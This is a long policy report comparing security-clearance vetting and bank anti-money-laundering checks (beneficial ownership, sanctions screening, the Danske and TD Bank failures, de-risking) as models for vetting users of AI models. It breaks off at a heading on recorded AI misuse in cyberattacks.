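The opposite error is refusing someone who would have kept every secret. It causes no scandal, and refusal rates do not measure it, because an agency that turns away 2% of applicants may be stopping real risks or rejecting loyal people with untidy lives. The evidence on spies suggests that many of the people refused would never have spied, since debt, heavy drinking and relatives abroad are common and espionage is extremely rare. Officials can reply that vetting is also meant to prevent carelessness, which is much more common than espionage,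 but the PERSEREC figures on spies do not test whether it does.

Delay harms people who are eventually approved. An applicant with relatives in several countries gives investigators more to check, and may wait well beyond the 82-day average for high-risk jobs. Even if every such applicant is cleared in the end, some will have lost the job to someone whose background took less time to check.

Unequal treatment is hard to detect from outcomes alone. Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, ten were Asian American and ten were Hispanic, higher shares than in earlier decades. Herbig links the change to a more diverse population. These numbers would be a poor reason to scrutinise either group more closely, because they are small and depend on whom the authorities chose to investigate and prosecute. Jonathan Pollard's case would also be a poor reason to suspect supporters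 of Israel. He spied for Israel and grew up in a family devoted to it, but Herbig and Wiskoff point out that many Americans support Israel wholeheartedly without spying for it.

A fair test for bias would compare applicants whose files are otherwise the same but who differ in race, where their relatives live or whether they have had psychiatric treatment. If officials refused one group more often, researchers would then need to check whether the approved members of that group had caused more trouble than other approved applicants. If they hadn't, the stricter treatment would be hard to defend.

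Fear of losing a clearance can also create the danger that vetting is meant to prevent. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth aircraft, fell into debt when his marriage failed in 1984. His five-year reinvestigation was approaching, and he expected to lose his clearance and his job once officials saw his finances. He offered secrets to the Soviet Union to raise money, and the FBI caught him. Vetting identified Edward Lee Howard as a risk, but he betrayed the CIA after it dismissed him. A lie-detector test had revealed his drug use and drinking. In revenge for his dismissal, he sold the secrets he remembered, then defected to the Soviet Union.

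Two cases cannot show how often this happens, though they suggest that a person who admits to debts or depression should have some chance of keeping the job. The guidelines already allow this, but an employee who does not believe it may still hide the problem, which leaves the agency knowing less and the employee easier to pressure.

### Deterrence and how to test it

Defenders of vetting can reasonably reply that, despite these failures, it may do most of its good by deterring people before an official reads a file. Someone with a secret allegiance may never apply, knowing that investigators will interview former classmates. An employee tempted to sell documents may hold back because unexplained money in their bank account would attract attention. No database records these cases, so a count of known spies could make a successful system look useless.

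The reply is plausible, but the history can't confirm it. The Defense Department cut the number of clearance holders from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000, and known espionage fell over the same period. Stronger deterrence could explain the fall, but so could the smaller number of people with secrets to sell or the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had been the main buyer. Cavanagh's case is evidence against the reply, because the prospect of a check frightened him into crime.

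Espionage is too rare to be a good test of whether checks deter misconduct, but agencies could study more common offences, such as mishandling documents or looking up files without a reason. When an agency introduces a new automated check, it could enrol staff in random order and tell them when their checks begin. If those enrolled first broke fewer rules than those still waiting, and the difference appeared before the checks had removed anyone, deterrence would be the likely cause.

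Measuring self-selection would require a different experiment. Recruiters could show some candidates the full questionnaire before they apply and others only after a job offer, then compare how many withdraw. They would also have to ask candidates why they withdrew, since some may want to protect their privacy or be ashamed of a debt.

Researchers could test the guidelines on borderline applicants. Some adjudicators are bound to be stricter than others, so if an agency assigned these cases at random, researchers could follow the people whom only the more lenient adjudicators would have approved. If those people break rules no more often than everyone else, the stricter adjudicators' refusals have not reduced the rate of rule-breaking. An AI company could run the same test with applicants for its lowest tier, and would get results sooner because it can see how each approved user behaves from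 the first day.

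## How banks check their customers

A bank checks whether a customer's payments fit what the customer said the account was for. This is a more modest task than that of a clearance official, who tries to forecast whether someone will stay trustworthy for years. Banks mainly look for money laundering, which means moving money from crime through accounts until it looks legitimate. They also look for terrorist financing and breaches of sanctions.

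The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that also assesses how well countries apply them. FATF (2012) sets out forty recommendations, which the task force has amended several times, most recently in 2025. The recommendations are not directly binding, so each country writes its own law. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a copy from the task force's Caribbean affiliate, contains the core of customer due diligence. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued its own rule, *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). The EU passed a single regulation in 2024, available on EUR-Lex, its legal database, and most of it will apply from July 2027.

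All three follow roughly the same sequence:

1. Identify the customer and verify the identity.
2. If the customer is a company, find its beneficial owners.
3. Learn what the account is for.
4. Rate the risk.
5. Carry out deeper checks on higher-risk customers, known as enhanced due diligence.
6. Monitor the transactions.
7. Report suspicions to the authorities.

### Establishing who the customer is

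An American bank must collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then check these against a document such as a passport, or against outside records such as a credit file. The EU regulation also requires the place of birth and every nationality. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the bank must confirm that the person opening the account has authority to act for it. If the bank cannot complete the checks, Recommendation 10 requires it to turn the customer away and consider reporting the attempt.

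Under the EU regulation, a bank may pay another firm to check identities, as Anthropic and OpenAI pay Persona. But the bank remains fully liable for that firm's mistakes. It must also decide for itself what risk rating to give the customer and whether to accept them.

### One company and its four shareholders

Suppose a penetration testing company applies for a bank account. Its founder owns 30% of the shares, an outside investor 24% and an early employee 16%. The other 30% belongs to a holding company registered in a foreign country where it has no staff and does no business. One woman owns 70% of the holding company, and a business partner owns the rest. A chief executive with no shares runs the testing company.

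eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out two tests that American banks use to identify the people behind a company. The ownership test covers every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company. The control test requires the company to name one person with significant responsibility for managing it, such as the chief executive. A company therefore names between one and five people, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.

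The founder easily meets the ownership test. For the woman behind the holding company, the bank multiplies the stakes along the chain. She falls short because 70% of 30% is 21%. If she also owned shares through a second company, the bank would add the two results. FinCEN describes this treatment of indirect owners in its guidance. The bank ends up with two names, the founder and the chief executive.

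The investor misses the ownership threshold by one percentage point. Suppose a shareholder agreement lets him appoint most of the directors. He can then have the chief executive replaced, so he controls the company in any ordinary sense. The American control test still doesn't require the company to name him, because it has to name only one manager and the chief executive qualifies. The bank may ask for more names if it sees a particular risk, but it doesn't have to. If five people owned 20% each, the bank would not have to identify any of them as owners.

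The EU also uses a 25% threshold, but a person can qualify as a beneficial owner through control alone. Someone who can appoint most of the board qualifies, whatever the size of their shareholding. Veto rights, family relationships and informal arrangements can also count as control. The woman behind the holding company qualifies too, because she controls a company that owns more than 25% of the customer.

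| Person | Share of the testing company | US rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 30% | Named as owner | Named as owner |
| Investor who appoints most directors | 24% | Not named | Named because of control |
| Early employee | 16% | Not named | Not named |
| Majority owner of the holding company | 21%, indirectly | Not named | Named because she controls a 30% shareholder |
| Minority owner of the holding company | 9%, indirectly | Not named | Not named |
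| Chief executive | None | Named as manager | Identified as a representative, not as an owner |

The EU may also lower the threshold, generally to 15% or less, for types of company that are especially exposed to money laundering. Banks would then identify more people, including the early employee who owns 16% and may have no influence, but they might still miss the person in charge.

The questionnaire on foreign ownership that companies complete for classified work would reveal much more. It would immediately show the holding company's stake, and the investor's too if he were foreign.

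An American bank also relies heavily on what a company tells it about its owners. The bank must verify that the people named are real, for which a photocopied document can be enough. But it may accept the company's word that these people are the owners, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, if a nominee holds shares on someone else's behalf, the company is supposed to name the real owner, but a company set up to launder money may well give a false name.

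### The American retreat from ownership records

Banks had expected a way to check those forms. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required tens of millions of companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, and reporting began in January 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025, made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and said it would delete the information that Americans had already filed. Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026) reports that this removed a database banks had hoped to use for due diligence.

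Some foreign companies must still report, but only if they have registered to do business in a US state, and only about owners who are not American. If the testing company in the example were American, it would not have to report anything. The holding company would not have to report either if it only owned the shares.

Banks must still ask about ownership themselves, though less often. Until February 2026, they had to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened an account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists the three occasions when they must still do so: when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on earlier information, and any other time the bank's risk procedures require it.

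On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing this change into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two further changes that follow from an executive order on illegal immigration and financial crime. Banks identifying a beneficial owner could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The rule would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale welcomes the end of repeated collection because asking the same customer the same questions achieves little, but warns that a later administration may examine why banks collected immigration data.

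None of these changes would reveal the investor with 24%. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, supports the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). Regulators made a similar case for two broader proposals in April and July, which would have supervisors pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This approach is reasonable, but it can't help a bank focus on dangerous owners whose names it never receives.

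The EU is moving in the opposite direction. Its banks will have to compare what a company tells them about its owners with a central register, and report most discrepancies within 14 days. AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), a draft from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would add detailed standards for the information banks collect.

### Turning the answers into a risk rating

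The bank next asks what the account is for. The EU regulation requires it to understand the purpose of the relationship and, where necessary, to find out how much money the customer expects to move, where the money will come from and where it will go. The testing company might say it expects about 15 payments a month from corporate clients, worth $200,000 in total, and plans to spend most of it on salaries and rent.

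The answers help the bank rate the customer's risk. Banks usually consider the customer, the countries involved, the product, and how the customer applied. Suppose this bank scores each from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Factor | What the bank knows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An ordinary trade, but part-owned by a foreign company with no business of its own | 3 |
| Country | The company is in a low-risk country, its shareholder in a secretive one | 2 |
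| Product | A business account that can send money abroad | 2 |
| Channel | An online application with no meeting | 2 |

The total is 9 out of 12, which this bank treats as high risk. If the shareholder had been a local manufacturer, the customer and country scores might each have been 1, and the total of 6 would have led only to standard checks.

The scores and the cut-off are invented for this example, but real banks also have to choose their own. The EU regulation lists many factors that raise or lower risk without giving them weights, so two banks can rate the same company differently and both comply with the law. Each bank must be able to show its supervisor that its checks suit the risks it has found. Some facts override the score. In the EU, for instance, a customer from a country the European Commission has designated high-risk always gets enhanced due diligence.

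For the testing company, enhanced due diligence could mean explaining where the holding company's money came from and showing contracts with its largest clients. A senior manager might have to approve the account. The bank would also have to update its information at least once a year, compared with every five years for most customers. If the bank asked for the shareholders' agreement, which it probably would never have done if the company had scored 6, it would discover the investor's power over the board.

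Banks can do simpler checks on low-risk customers. An EU bank may let them use an account for up to 60 days before it verifies their identity, provided it still monitors them. The FATF revised its standards in 2025 to encourage such simplified checks, partly because stricter ones had kept poor people out of the banking system.

### Matching names against lists

Banks also check the names of customers and their known owners against two kinds of list. Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a government has forbidden others to deal with. Commercial firms compile most of the other lists, which name politically exposed persons, such as ministers, senior judges and generals, along with their families and close associates.

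Exact matching would miss too much, because people make typing errors and many names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Software therefore scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the letters that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other. Turning "Yusuf Hadad" into "Youssef Haddad" takes four changes. Since the longer name has 14 characters, including the space, the similarity is 1 − 4/14, or about 71%. A bank that reviews only matches above 85% would miss this one. Lowering the limit to 70% would catch it, along with many strangers who have similar names. Staff then compare dates of birth, nationalities and addresses to rule the strangers out.

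The two lists have different consequences. If a customer really is under sanctions, the bank generally has to refuse the business or freeze the money. A politically exposed person may be listed only because their job exposes them to bribery. EU banks can accept such customers with a senior manager's approval, but must establish the source of their wealth and monitor them more closely. The extra scrutiny continues for at least a year after they leave office. American rules specifically require such scrutiny only for private banking accounts held for senior foreign officials.

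A bank can screen only the names it has. American sanctions extend to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half the shares. A sanctioned investor's 24% stake in the testing company would not alone bring the company under sanctions, and an American bank might never learn his name.

### Looking for payments that don't fit

Once the account is open, the bank compares what happens in it with what the customer said would happen. FinCEN made this explicit in its 2016 rule, under which the bank learns the nature and purpose of the relationship to build a risk profile, then uses the profile to recognise suspicious transactions.

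Suppose the testing company receives $4,000 from each of 40 private individuals in one week, and sends nearly all of the $160,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange within hours. The payers, amounts and speed don't match what the company described, so the bank's software raises an alert. An analyst might ask for invoices to check whether there is an innocent explanation, such as fees for a training course, although a company running a course would normally spend some of the money on running it.

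Banks can report a suspicion without having to prove a crime. An American bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN within 30 days of detecting them. Under the EU regulation, banks must report suspicions whatever the amount, and hold a suspect payment until they have done so. They may then make the payment if the authorities have not told them otherwise within three working days. Banks may not tell the customer about the report.

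The bank never has to decide whether the chief executive is a good person. The security researcher who broke into her university's network at 19 would have to explain the break-in to a clearance official, but a bank opening her current account would probably never hear about it and would have little reason to care. Her father in Portugal would matter to the bank only if money began to move between them in a way that her income did not explain. Banks do give some weight to character, since a customer's reputation is one of the risk factors in the EU regulation, but reputation mostly affects how closely they look at the account.

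Checking customers' behaviour against their declared purpose suits an AI company better than a clearance investigation would, because the company can already see what users do with its model. However, this works only if misuse looks different from the declared purpose. A security-testing firm's bank account looks different when criminals use it to move money, but the firm's requests to a model may look the same whether its staff are testing a client's network or attacking a stranger's. "Penetration testing" is therefore too vague a purpose to monitor against. A list of the systems the firm has permission to test would be far more useful.

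### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

The first detailed proposal to apply bank-style customer checks to AI focused on the computers used to train models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check their largest customers. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover only developers of the most advanced models. Cloud companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers.

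Egan and Heim argued mainly that renting out chips is easier to control than selling them. Once a chip is exported, the seller has little say over who uses it, whereas a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power and cut it off at any time. At the time, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent them remotely. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the scheme would not address every risk from AI, and that other countries would need to adopt similar rules because customers could otherwise go to a foreign provider.

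In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, using a 25% ownership test and a control test much like those in banking. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a strong enough programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, so the department was willing to accept good monitoring in place of some vetting.

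The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reporting of training runs. The identity checks were based on an order from his first term, which remained in force, but the proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It would have required cloud companies to work out which of their customers were foreign, the same problem Anthropic faced in June 2026.

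Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have done little about the misuse of finished models. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, but an intruder who asks an existing one for a working exploit uses very little. A cloud company looking for unusually large customers would have no reason to notice the intruder.

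## What bank checks have missed and how well they predict crime

The rules on customer due diligence leave most of the work to private firms, which can lose business by asking hard questions. To find out whether firms ask them, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent thousands of emails posing as customers. Many firms didn't ask for a passport, and obviously risky customers got much the same treatment as ordinary ones. Two large money-laundering cases also suggest that banks often had the information they needed but did little with it.

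### Buying an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account. Company-formation agents sell shell companies online and often deliver them within days. International standards require countries to make sure the authorities can find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on the agent asking for proof of identity.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, describe 7,466 approaches to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, made around 2010 and 2011. They wrote as 21 invented consultants who wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential, and who asked what documents they would need. The team varied the emails and assigned the versions at random, as in a drug trial:

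- In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway.
- In the corruption version, he worked in government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan.
- In the terrorism version, he lived in Saudi Arabia, advised Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism.
- In another version, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

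Overall, 48% of the replies included no request for proper identification (a certified copy of an official photo ID), and 22% included no request for any identification. The table excludes the separate American sample and gives results as shares of all the emails sent.

| Version | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
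| Corruption | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Agents reacted to the terrorism version mostly by not answering. Among those who did answer, 37% asked for certified documents, only slightly more than the 34% for the baseline. The share was 33% for the corruption version. The offer of extra money, which international guidance lists as a warning sign, lowered it to 28%. Telling agents about the rules, or about penalties for breaking them, did not make them more likely to comply.

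An agent who ignores a suspicious email has in effect refused the customer, but it is hard to know whether the agent meant to. When the team later sent a harmless inquiry to agents who had never replied, most ignored that too, so they probably don't answer emails from strangers.

Agents in offshore tax havens asked for ID more often than agents in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which was the opposite of what most people expected. A buyer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for ID, but only about ten in the OECD. Of the American agents who replied, 41.5% asked for nothing, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries complied less. In *Global Shell Games*, a shorter account of the experiment, Sharman (2014) adds that a country's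 official FATF rating on this rule was almost unrelated to how its agents behaved. But several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, which suggests that the check can work when a supervisor enforces it.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches ending in an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share in which the agent asked for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two groups of agents differed, so this is weak evidence that checks got worse, but there is little sign of improvement. Many of the new laws set up public registers of owners, but details could be entered without proof, and one entry in the British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

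### Asking a bank for an account

Banks have more reason than company agents to check customers carefully, because they face stricter supervision and much larger fines. For their second experiment, the researchers registered real companies in several countries and emailed about 5,000 internationally connected banks to ask about opening an account. The baseline companies were in Australia and New Zealand. Others were in tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles) or in countries associated with corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh) or terrorism (Pakistan). Some emails said that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers varied the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks took more care with richer customers or more risks for them.

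*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021), reports a response rate of 22.7%, or 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails. Banks more often refused Pakistani entities and customers who demanded secrecy, but the banks that remained willing to do business did not check these customers more carefully. The amount of money made no significant difference. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected the banks to react much more strongly to risk.

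In the summary published with the final data, Findley and colleagues judge the banks a little less harshly, calling them "moderately responsive to risk" but describing the effects as small. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that large organisations follow routines. A clerk with a standard list of documents sends it to everyone, whatever the rules say about judging each customer's risk.

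This experiment shows that banks rarely sorted customers by risk at first contact, but it doesn't show what they would have done before opening an account. A bank should ask every company for its owner's identification, so asking safe and risky customers alike is not a failure. Banks might have begun enhanced due diligence, such as asking where the money came from, only after the first few emails.

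Other evidence suggests that the later checks are often poor too. A British regulator found in 2011 that more than half the banks it surveyed had not done the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some explained that the customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and had too often become a box-ticking exercise. He was criticizing the system from the inside to urge governments to do better, so his figure is not a measurement.

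### Owners whom Danske Bank did not know

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of some 10,000 foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many of the customers were shell companies. The fullest account is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). The bank commissioned it from Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that also advised the bank on other matters and does not call the investigation fully independent.

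The branch had correctly rated these customers as high risk but did not carry out the checks that should have followed. Staff did not know enough about who owned the companies or where their money came from. Some customers were unregulated intermediaries moving money for people whose names the branch did not have. Nobody checked customers against lists of politically exposed persons, or incoming payments against sanctions lists.

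The investigators later examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those that showed the most warning signs, and found nearly all of them suspicious. The main reasons were simple:

- About 3,500 shared an address, phone number or other detail with companies already identified as suspicious.
- About 1,700 moved sums through their accounts that didn't fit the revenue they had publicly reported.
- About 500 had links to laundering schemes that were already public.

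Fifty-three of the customers were Danish partnerships registered at seven addresses in Copenhagen. A clerk looking at one application would not have noticed this, but a search of the whole customer list would have revealed it. An AI company could likewise search its applicants for supposedly unrelated firms that share an address or a device.

The investigators applied the label "suspicious" whenever they found grounds for suspicion that they could not rule out, which is a low standard. Bruun & Hjejle did not conclude that any particular customer had laundered money. But in 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to defrauding American banks and agreed to forfeit $2 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, employees in Estonia conspired with customers to hide the nature of their transactions, partly by using shell companies. The branch sent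 $160 billion through American banks, and Danske lied to those banks about its controls.

The American banks had asked Danske how it checked its customers, as a form of due diligence. Danske, a large, licensed bank in a well-regulated country, gave false answers. Anthropic relies on similar statements when an organisation attests that it has screened its own staff.

Identity checks can similarly fail even when the document is genuine, because the person presenting it may have borrowed it or may have agreed to stand in for the account's real owner.

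### Monitoring on a fixed budget at TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper programme against money laundering. In an announcement reproduced by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department blamed a policy that executives called the "flat cost paradigm", which did not let the budget grow from year to year even as profits and risks grew.

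Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Its software did not cover most cheques or most domestic electronic transfers. From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new scenarios, the patterns that make the software raise an alert. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, and five employees helped another network by issuing cash cards.

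FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how the shortage of staff affected each step. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. As analysts worked through it, they found more accounts the bank needed to close, which created a second backlog. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed all requests to close personal accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom the bank had already decided to drop received more than $5 billion before the bank closed their accounts, an average of over $250,000 per account.

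In this case an analyst had noticed the customer, investigated and recommended closing the account, but the delay made that work nearly useless. FinCEN criticised TD Bank for having no process to restrict such customers in the meantime. A delay would be worse with a cyber-capable model, because a user under review could obtain a working exploit in an afternoon. An AI company can restrict users more easily than a bank can, for instance by returning them to the standard safeguards until someone has read the alert.

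### Warnings that changed nothing

Both banks had also received warnings that did not depend on sophisticated software. In 2007, months after Danske bought the Estonian business, Russia's central bank warned Danske, through the Danish regulator (the FSA), of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". The Estonian regulator published a critical inspection report the same year. The Danish FSA says that when it asked Danske about the branch, the bank's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor replied that there was no problem.

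In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Estonian branch onto the group's computer systems because it would cost too much. The move would have brought the branch under the group's own monitoring. Without it, managers in Copenhagen had little view of the branch's business, and the documents were often in Estonian or Russian. A bank that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship in 2013 over money-laundering concerns. An employee at the branch blew the whistle later that year, and internal auditors confirmed the failings in early 2014, but Danske did not close most of the accounts until the second half of 2015.

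In 2020, an internal TD Bank report listed a New York clothing company among the customers that handled the most cash. The company was moving $8 million to $20 million a quarter during the pandemic, when many cash businesses were shrinking, and an analyst had flagged it. According to FinCEN, the official in charge of compliance responded only by asking for the report quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man associated with the company over an illegal money-moving business.

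The people who ignored these warnings had reasons to. The Estonian business was very profitable, and TD Bank's compliance managers listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments. Anyone designing vetting for AI models should therefore ask who can suspend a large customer, and whether that person's pay or budget depends on keeping the customer.

### How often an alert or a report leads anywhere

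Consultants and software companies often say that about 95% of banks' alerts are false. The claim is plausible, though some who repeat it sell products meant to reduce false alerts. One of the better sources is *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts.

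The true share of false alerts could be lower than 96%, because an analyst may combine several alerts about one customer in a single report. But it could be higher, because a report records only a suspicion, and some reports concern honest people. Banks also have reason to report too much, since regulators punish them for missing a crime but rarely for reporting an innocent customer.

The same survey found that, at the median bank that kept count, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure leaves out much of the reports' use, because investigators can search them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Banks use the figure to argue that most of their reports are wasted.

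*From Suspicion to Action* (2017), by the EU's police agency, Europol, found that authorities further investigated only about 10% of the reports they received, a share that had not changed since 2006. This average combines countries with different reporting rules. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands received more than 65% of all the reports, and Dutch firms must report "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones. A low rate in the Netherlands may reflect a decision to collect more reports and sort them later.

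None of these figures measures the predictive value of a bank's checks, because banks rarely find out which of the customers they reported were criminals. A bank usually sees only the payments just before and after its own customer's, and the crime that produced the money may have happened several steps earlier in another country.

Misses are even harder to count than false alarms, because nobody normally goes back to examine the customers a bank did not report. An exception is Danske's Estonian branch, which had reported 653 of the 10,000 foreign customers to the authorities. Even if all 653 were among the roughly 6,200 that investigators later found suspicious, the branch had reported only about one in ten of the suspicious customers. TD Bank processed more than $300 million for a fraudulent investment scheme and had records of the payments, but reported nothing until the police asked about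 it in 2021. Its first reports covered about 1% of the suspicious transactions, and a report in 2024 covered about 98%.

Both cases involved exceptionally bad compliance, so their miss rates are a poor guide to the rate at an average bank. But they show that a small number of reports is not evidence that a bank's customers are honest.

### How much criminal money the system stops

The best-known estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), is that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2009, or 2.7% of the world economy, and that the authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of it.

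Both numbers in that fraction are rough. Nobody can observe the total, so the UN researchers derived it from earlier estimates, many of them based on the drug trade. They saw some support for it in the International Monetary Fund's range of 2% to 5% of the world economy, but that range came from a 1998 speech by the fund's managing director, who called it a "consensus range" and gave no method. The figure for seizures is incomplete because many countries publish little about them.

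It is fairly safe to conclude that governments seize very little laundered money, even though the total laundered is uncertain. The UN's range for that total was 2.1% to 4% of the world economy, which would put the share seized between about 0.14% and 0.26%.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the policy has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. The impact estimate again divides known recoveries by a rough global total, and the cost estimate extrapolates from industry surveys. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) used different data and estimated that EU countries confiscated about €1.2 billion a year out of €110 billion in criminal profits, or 1.1%, more than ten times Pol's share.

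Even a 100% seizure rate would be a poor measure of how well bank checks work, because police seize some money without a bank's help, and a bank that turns a criminal away leaves nothing to seize. Judging the vetting of AI users only by the number of accounts closed would be a similar mistake.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

Some banks refuse whole groups of customers rather than judge each one individually, a practice known as de-risking. Suppose a money-transfer firm earns a bank $30,000 a year in fees, and proper checks on it cost $20,000. If the firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leading to a $50 million fine, the expected fine is $50,000 a year. The bank then expects to lose $40,000 a year by keeping the firm as a customer, even though the firm is almost certainly honest.

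In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to support their families in Somalia, where there were hardly any working banks. Charities have similar trouble because they often send money to the places banks consider riskiest. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a survey by the Charity & Security Network, found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had problems with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6% had lost an account. The network campaigns on the issue, but its figures are more believable because it reported few account closures, which would have drawn more attention than delays.

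The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) named profit as the main reason for de-risking. It found that the worst affected were smaller money-transfer firms, charities in high-risk places and foreign banks with little business to offer. Large customers in the same places are worth the cost of checking. The customers who lose their banks are therefore the least profitable, not necessarily the most dangerous, and many never learn why.

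In the bank experiment too, the banks that reacted to an alarming customer mostly refused instead of asking more questions. FinCEN has encouraged banks to consider other steps, such as closer monitoring or limits on particular services. An AI company faces the same temptation to refuse independent researchers and applicants from poorer countries, who take time to check. Refusing one would lose the company only a small subscription, while approving the wrong one could bring bad publicity.

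De-risking can also make crime harder to find. A money-transfer firm that loses its bank may switch to cash or to a bank with weaker controls, and investigators will then see less of its business.

### What the checks may deter, and the records they leave

Like security clearances, bank checks may deter people who never appear in the figures. Thieves who expect questions about a large deposit have to find and pay helpers and accept delays, and some may give up. In the Danske and TD Bank cases, launderers spent money on shell companies, nominees and bribes to staff, which they would not have needed if nobody had been checking. They could evidently afford this, but no one has measured how many other people the expense stopped.

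Findley, Gullo and colleagues found some evidence that rules affect behaviour. They compared the strictness of countries' laws in 2010 with what company agents did in the experiment, and found that agents in stricter countries complied more often. The laws accounted for about 17% of the variation between countries. Strict countries may also differ in other ways, such as having better-funded regulators, so the laws may have caused only part of that 17%.

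The case for keeping records is stronger. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72% said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey doesn't show how many of those investigations would have failed without the reports, but it is strong evidence that investigators read them.

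Records can be useful even when checks fail. The Danske investigators could work through 87 million payments because the branch had kept the data, and they found shared addresses and mismatched revenues that staff had missed years earlier. They could follow the money from one company to the next, but where the branch had never learned who owned a company, they could not identify the owner from the payment records alone.

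## Recorded misuse of AI in cyberattacks and what vetting could have stopped

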